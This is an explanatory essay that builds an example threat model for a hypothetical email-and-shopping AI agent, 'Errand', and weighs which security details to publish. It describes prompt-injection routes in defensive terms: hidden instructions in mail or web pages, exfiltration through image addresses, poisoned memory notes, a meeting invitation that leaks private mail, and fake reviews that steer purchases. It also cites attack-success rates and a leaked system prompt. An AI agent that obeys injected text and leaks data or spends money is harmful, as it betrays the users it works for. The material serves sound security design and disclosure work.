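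Voluntary publication will also take less work under the Act, because developers of the agents it covers will have to do the analysis anyway by December 2027. To publish it, they will mainly need to edit it for outsiders. Kohnfelder and Shostack expect customers to start asking why a document that already exists isn't public.

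## A worked example of what to publish and what to withhold

Suppose the mail assistant's developer adds a browser and a payment card and sells the result as Errand. A user can ask Errand to find last year's invoice for printer ink, look for a cheaper shop and order two cartridges. Errand runs on the developer's servers. It needs the user's approval to send an email, but it can spend up to $200 in any 30-day period without approval.

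Real products have been more cautious about purchases. Willison (2025), a programmer who often writes about prompt injection, quotes the default settings of Anthropic's browser extension, which asked users before "publishing, purchasing, or sharing personal data". Errand's customers don't want to confirm every order for an ink cartridge, so its developer needs another way to limit the damage.

### Errand's threat model

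The main assets are the contents of the mailbox, the user's money, the login tokens and card number that the harness holds, and the user's reputation as an email sender. The user's other accounts are also assets, because many websites let people reset a password through an emailed link, and an attacker who controls an agent with both a mailbox and a browser could use those links to take over the accounts. The developer also lists the websites that Errand visits, because Errand could harm them even without an attacker.

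Errand has five trust boundaries:

1. Text from messages and web pages enters the model's context.
2. The model's output becomes a command that the harness may carry out.
3. A payment request passes from the harness to the card service.
4. The approval screen shows the user what Errand is about to send.
5. The user's text leaves the developer's servers for the company that supplies the model.

The payment boundary follows a rule from the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a specification for purchases by agents. The rule says validation "MUST happen in deterministic code", even when an agent has the validating role. Errand's card service therefore adds up the purchases and refuses any that would exceed the limit, whatever the model has generated. AP2 also relies on a trusted screen that creates a payment permission only after the user has consented. Errand's settings page serves as that screen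 for the $200 limit.

The developer considers four attackers: a stranger who sends the user mail, the owner of a website that Errand visits, someone who takes over a supplier, and a thief with the user's unlocked phone. Like Chromium, it excludes the thief because such a person can do anything the user can. If an attacker takes over the model's supplier, the spending limit still holds, because the card service belongs to a different company.

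| Claimed property | What would show that it had failed |
|---|---|
| No email leaves the user's mailbox until the user has approved its recipients and exact text | One unapproved email |
| Errand starts no payment that would take the 30-day total above the user's limit | A total of $200.01 |
| The model never receives the card number or a login token | Either one in the model's context |
| Errand reads only the mail folders that the user has chosen | Text from another folder in a reply |
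| Errand's replies load nothing from outside addresses | An image that the user's app fetches from a stranger's server |
| Only the user can change the limit or the folders, on a page that Errand can't open | A setting that changes during a task |

The developer disclaims four protections:

- Instructions hidden in a message or web page may steer Errand, and may do so again in later sessions if they get into its notes.
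- A stranger's text may distort Errand's summaries and shopping recommendations.
- When a task uses both mail and the web, text from the mail may reach websites.
- Within the spending limit, Errand may buy the wrong thing or use a dishonest shop.

Users have duties as well. They should leave out folders that contain bank statements or password-reset messages, read each email before approving it, set the limit to a sum they can afford to lose, and check their purchases every month.

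### Checking the threats against MATRA

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) models a similar product in an invented setting. A lone developer runs an online booking platform and lets OpenClaw answer customers' emails, run commands and query the customer database. The paper lists seven assets and nine harmful outcomes, and rates the impact of eight of the outcomes as high. Its four sources of threat are a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider, and accidents.

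MATRA breaks each outcome into steps that must all succeed. To steal customer data, a malicious customer must both steer the model with injected text and get the data out. The researchers rate each step by its easiest route, take the lower of the two ratings as the likelihood, and combine that with the impact to get a score of up to 9.

With OpenClaw's default settings, data theft scored 9. Running commands in a sandbox without network access didn't lower the score, because the agent could still send the data by email or put it in the address of an image that the Telegram app would fetch automatically. Limiting who the agent could email and cleaning its replies lowered the score to 3, although the model was still just as easy to steer.

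Errand's developer had guarded email in its first draft but forgotten images, so it added the claim about outside addresses. In another outcome in the case study, an attacker weakens the agent's settings, so the developer added the claim about settings. In a third, an attacker plants false entries in the agent's memory, so it added the warning about notes.

The comparison also shows a risk that none of the claims removes. Errand's browser can carry text from the mailbox to any website, so mail theft would still score 9, because MATRA rates a step by its easiest route. The developer could forbid tasks that use both mail and the web, but then Errand couldn't compare an old invoice with a shop's prices, which is what people buy it for. Instead, the developer lets users turn off the combination and discloses the risk.

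Accidents need attention too. In the case study, someone asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and it cancels paid ones too because its database command leaves out the condition "unpaid". Errand could order 20 cartridges instead of two. Van hamme and colleagues reduced the booking risk score from 6 to 3 by giving the agent read-only access to the database, and Errand's spending limit reduces the harm from mistakes in the same way. Their scores are expert judgements, though, and their case study has no purchases, so it can't show whether $200 is a sensible limit.

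### One residual risk in numbers

Suppose the developer tests Errand in its default settings and finds that 1 percent of injected messages cause an unwanted purchase. Anthropic wrote of its own browser agent in November 2025 that a 1 percent attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk". One reason is that attackers can try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 of them all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37 percent. The chance of at least one success is therefore

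1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 1% per attempt | At 0.1% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

Attempts are independent only if the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. Tests of real agents don't fit this assumption. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With safeguards on, 2.05 percent of the attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, we would expect at least one success in about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in only 18.

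An older model shows the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7 percent for one attempt, 33.6 percent for ten and 63 percent for 100. The formula predicts 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for 100.

The likely explanation is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose one Errand user in 20 has a setup in which each attempt succeeds 20 percent of the time, and attacks on everyone else always fail. The average rate is still 1 percent, but after 100 attempts on each user, the attacker has succeeded against about 5 percent of users instead of 63 percent.

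Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that favour the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better on later attempts. Anthropic also warns that the same email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it. At a success rate of 1 percent, a message sent to a thousand users will harm ten of them on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. If they are independent, the number will usually be close to ten. If every copy of Errand reacts identically, one message in 100 will harm all thousand users and the rest will harm nobody.

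The result also depends on the attacker. When Anthropic repeated the coding test with a stronger attacker, the success rate with safeguards rose from 2.05 to 12.8 percent, and the attacker succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Even a result of zero needs an explanation, because the test may have missed vulnerable scenarios. With the strongest safeguards on, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in any of 110 browser scenarios. But if 2.7 percent of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 110 would include none of them about 5 percent of the time.

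A spending limit caps the loss even when these estimates are wrong. By the independence formula, a user who receives 100 injected messages in 30 days has a 63 percent chance of an unwanted purchase, so the expected loss is at most 63 percent of $200, or about $127. Halving the attack success rate lowers the chance to 39 percent and the expected loss to $79, while halving the limit lowers the expected loss to $63. Against 500 messages, halving the success rate makes almost no difference, but halving the limit still halves the maximum loss. The limit applies to any 30-day period because a calendar-month limit would let an attacker take $200 on the last day of one month and another $200 the next day.

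The limit protects only money. Nothing comparable caps the harm from a leaked medical letter, though users can reduce it by connecting fewer folders.

The developer's public entry could read: "In our tests of version 3.2 with default settings, one injected message in 100 caused an unwanted purchase. Our testers knew how Errand works. A persistent attacker may well succeed, but can't take more than your limit in any 30 days."

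### Sorting the entries

| Entry | Who can read it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assets, trust boundaries and attackers | Public | Anyone who uses Errand can work out most of this |
| Claimed properties | Public | Researchers need them to know what to test |
| Disclaimers and users' duties | Public | Users can act on them |
| Test results, with the settings and type of attacker | Public | Buyers can't judge the risk without them |
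| Names of the main model and any substitutes | Public | The test results apply only to those models |
| Log format and how long the developer keeps logs | Under agreement | An employer's security team needs them, but they could help an intruder hide |
| Full list of suppliers and component versions | Under agreement | Integrators need to check it, but attackers could use many such lists to choose a shared target |
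| Detection thresholds | Internal | Attackers could stay just below them, and customers can't use them |
| Working attack messages | Internal, and shared with the model's supplier | They would work against customers immediately |
| Specific flaws awaiting a fix | Internal until the fix or a deadline | Early details help attackers more than users |
| Internal names of tools, servers and staff | Internal | Customers have no use for them |

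Withholding the thresholds is easy, since the developer can still disclose that it monitors Errand and pauses suspicious accounts.

Unfixed flaws are harder to sort. If the developer expects to repair a flaw within days, it can wait to publish the details until the flaw is fixed. If the repair will take months and users can avoid the problem, the developer should publish the effect and the workaround but not the method of attack. A weakness that nobody expects to repair, such as the path from mail to websites, belongs among the disclaimers.

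Internal names are hard to keep secret, so no defence should depend on them. According to 凤凰网's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026), a Chinese news article, a hacker published Claude Fable 5.1's instructions and the definitions of 46 tools within hours of the model's release.

### Editing the internal document

Kohnfelder and Shostack recommend the cuts and the security review as part of a nine-step process, which also includes collecting the documents, considering a standard form and getting final approval. They expect few of their precautions to matter in practice, because threat models usually describe a design and not its implementation. Several of the steps are harder when the product is an agent.

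The first difficulty is collecting the documents. Some of Errand's safety rules are written only in the instructions that the harness gives the model. Others depend on the model supplier's tests, which the developer can link to but can't vouch for.

Choosing how much detail to publish is difficult because a written instruction to a model is both the design and the implementation, whereas a programmer can describe a check on incoming data without revealing its code. The developer can publish the purpose of each instruction and withhold its wording. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, attackers who had the wording gained a large advantage.

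Kohnfelder and Shostack allow a redacted entry such as "Our trade secret X defends against Y". They compare it to banknotes, whose printers admit to using secret marks without revealing them. Banknotes would still be hard to forge if everyone knew the marks, because forgers would also need the special paper. Errand's injection detector has no such backup. An attacker who knew exactly how it worked could probably evade it, so the developer should publish how often it fails and shouldn't base any claim on the detector.

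They also let developers leave out threats that a redesign has eliminated, such as attacks on a network connection that no longer exists. But removing a tool may not eliminate the threat it posed. If Errand's developer removed the send tool, Errand might still open the user's webmail in its browser and send a message there. The developer should therefore keep unwanted email in the threat model and make the harness block webmail sites.

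Kohnfelder and Shostack warn that omitting a real, unmitigated threat from a threat model is "a good hint for attackers". If an agent's threat model had no entry for prompt injection, attackers could infer that its developer hadn't considered the problem. There is no generally accepted format for agent threat models, so Errand's developer borrows Apache Magpie's pattern of claims, disclaimers and rules for sorting reports.

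They suggest asking a few customers to read the draft. Errand's developer could ask a purchasing manager what "text from the mail may reach websites" means for their company's mail. Executives and lawyers can't review every release of a product that changes weekly. The developer can put the test results on a separate dated page for engineers to update, and ask for final approval only when a claim or disclaimer changes.

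### Three reports

Magpie's maintainers check disclaimers before claims, but Errand's developer checks claims first. Most attacks on Errand begin with injected text, so the developer could otherwise use the disclaimer about hidden instructions to dismiss nearly all of them.

In the first report, a researcher sends the user a meeting invitation with hidden instructions. Errand accepts it and includes text from the user's private mail in a note to the organiser. The mail service sends the acceptance as an email, but the approval screen never appears because the developer had thought of invitations as calendar entries. The report is valid because an email left the mailbox without approval. The developer turns off replies to invitations the same day, fixes the approval check, and then publishes the details.

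In the second report, a fake product review leads Errand to buy a $60 kettle from a dishonest shop, although the user asked for a cheap one. The developer closes the report as excluded because the purchase is within the limit, no claim has failed, and two disclaimers cover distorted recommendations and dishonest shops. The user has still lost money, so the developer counts such cases and will reconsider the exclusion if they become common.

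In the third report, a web page gets Errand to start a free trial. Forty days later, the shop charges the card $180 for a year's subscription. Errand has already spent $150 in that period, so the total reaches $330. The claim is still literally true because Errand didn't start the payment that broke the limit, but no disclaimer covers charges that a shop starts later. The developer didn't foresee this case and has to correct its public statement that an attacker can't take more than the limit.

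AP2 offers one remedy. According to a guide to the protocol from the company Eco, a payment permission can specify a budget, allowed payees, a range of dates and rules for recurring charges. Errand's developer could forbid recurring charges by default and have the card service refuse any charge above the limit, whoever starts it. The developer would then rewrite the claim to cover every charge to Errand's card.

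### When to revise the document

The free-trial report requires a revision because the threat model did not address it. The developer should also revise the model after adding a tool or a source of text, changing a default setting, or learning of a successful attack on a similar product. Kohnfelder and Shostack add less obvious triggers, including sales lost over security concerns and evidence that users lack the skill the design assumes. For Errand, such evidence might be that most users approve emails within two seconds. They also recommend a periodic review, such as once a year.

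A change of model should always trigger new tests, even when the product's name and the rest of its code stay the same. The model can change in the middle of a task. When certain safety filters block a request to Fable 5.1, an older Claude model answers instead. In Anthropic's browser test without the extra safeguards, this happened in about 16 percent of the attempts, but those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in roughly 12 percent of the attempts where an older model answered and in under 1 percent of the others.

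The older models may not fully explain that difference. Anthropic had developed the attacks against another older Claude model, and the filters may have reacted more often in scenarios that were easy to attack. On a separate set of attacks from the security company Gray Swan, success rates were about equal with and without a substitute. Errand's developer can't tell in advance which result will apply to its product, so it should test every model that might answer and name them all beside the results.

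### Whether the public part is useful

The developer can now check Errand's public entries, one at a time, against Mavaddat's dilemma between a useful threat model and a safe one.

| Public entry | What a buyer can decide | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves every email | Whether staff have time to read each one | To fool the user or look for a way around the screen |
| The card service enforces the limit | How much money to put at risk | To keep each theft small and target many users |
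| Errand reads only chosen folders | Which mail to connect | That mail in other folders is out of reach |
| One injected message in 100 causes a purchase | Whether to let Errand shop unattended | Roughly how many messages an attack might take |
| Mail text may reach websites | Whether to allow tasks that use both | Which tasks to target |

The first three entries help buyers considerably. Attackers gain little from them, because the limit and the approval screen still work against someone who knows about them. The attack success rate helps attackers plan a little, but they would still have to write a message that works. Anthropic points out that real attackers typically don't know the details of the system they attack, whereas its test attackers could practise on the same scenarios. Errand's public threat model would remove some of that disadvantage, though a trial account would remove more.

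The last entry poses a real dilemma, because a law firm needs to know that its clients' letters could reach a stranger's website, but attackers could use the same sentence to find the tasks where this can happen. A vaguer warning, such as "Errand may share data", would protect nobody because it wouldn't prompt the firm to change a setting. The developer can publish the sentence and switch the combination off by default for business accounts, so that a firm has to read the warning before it takes the risk.
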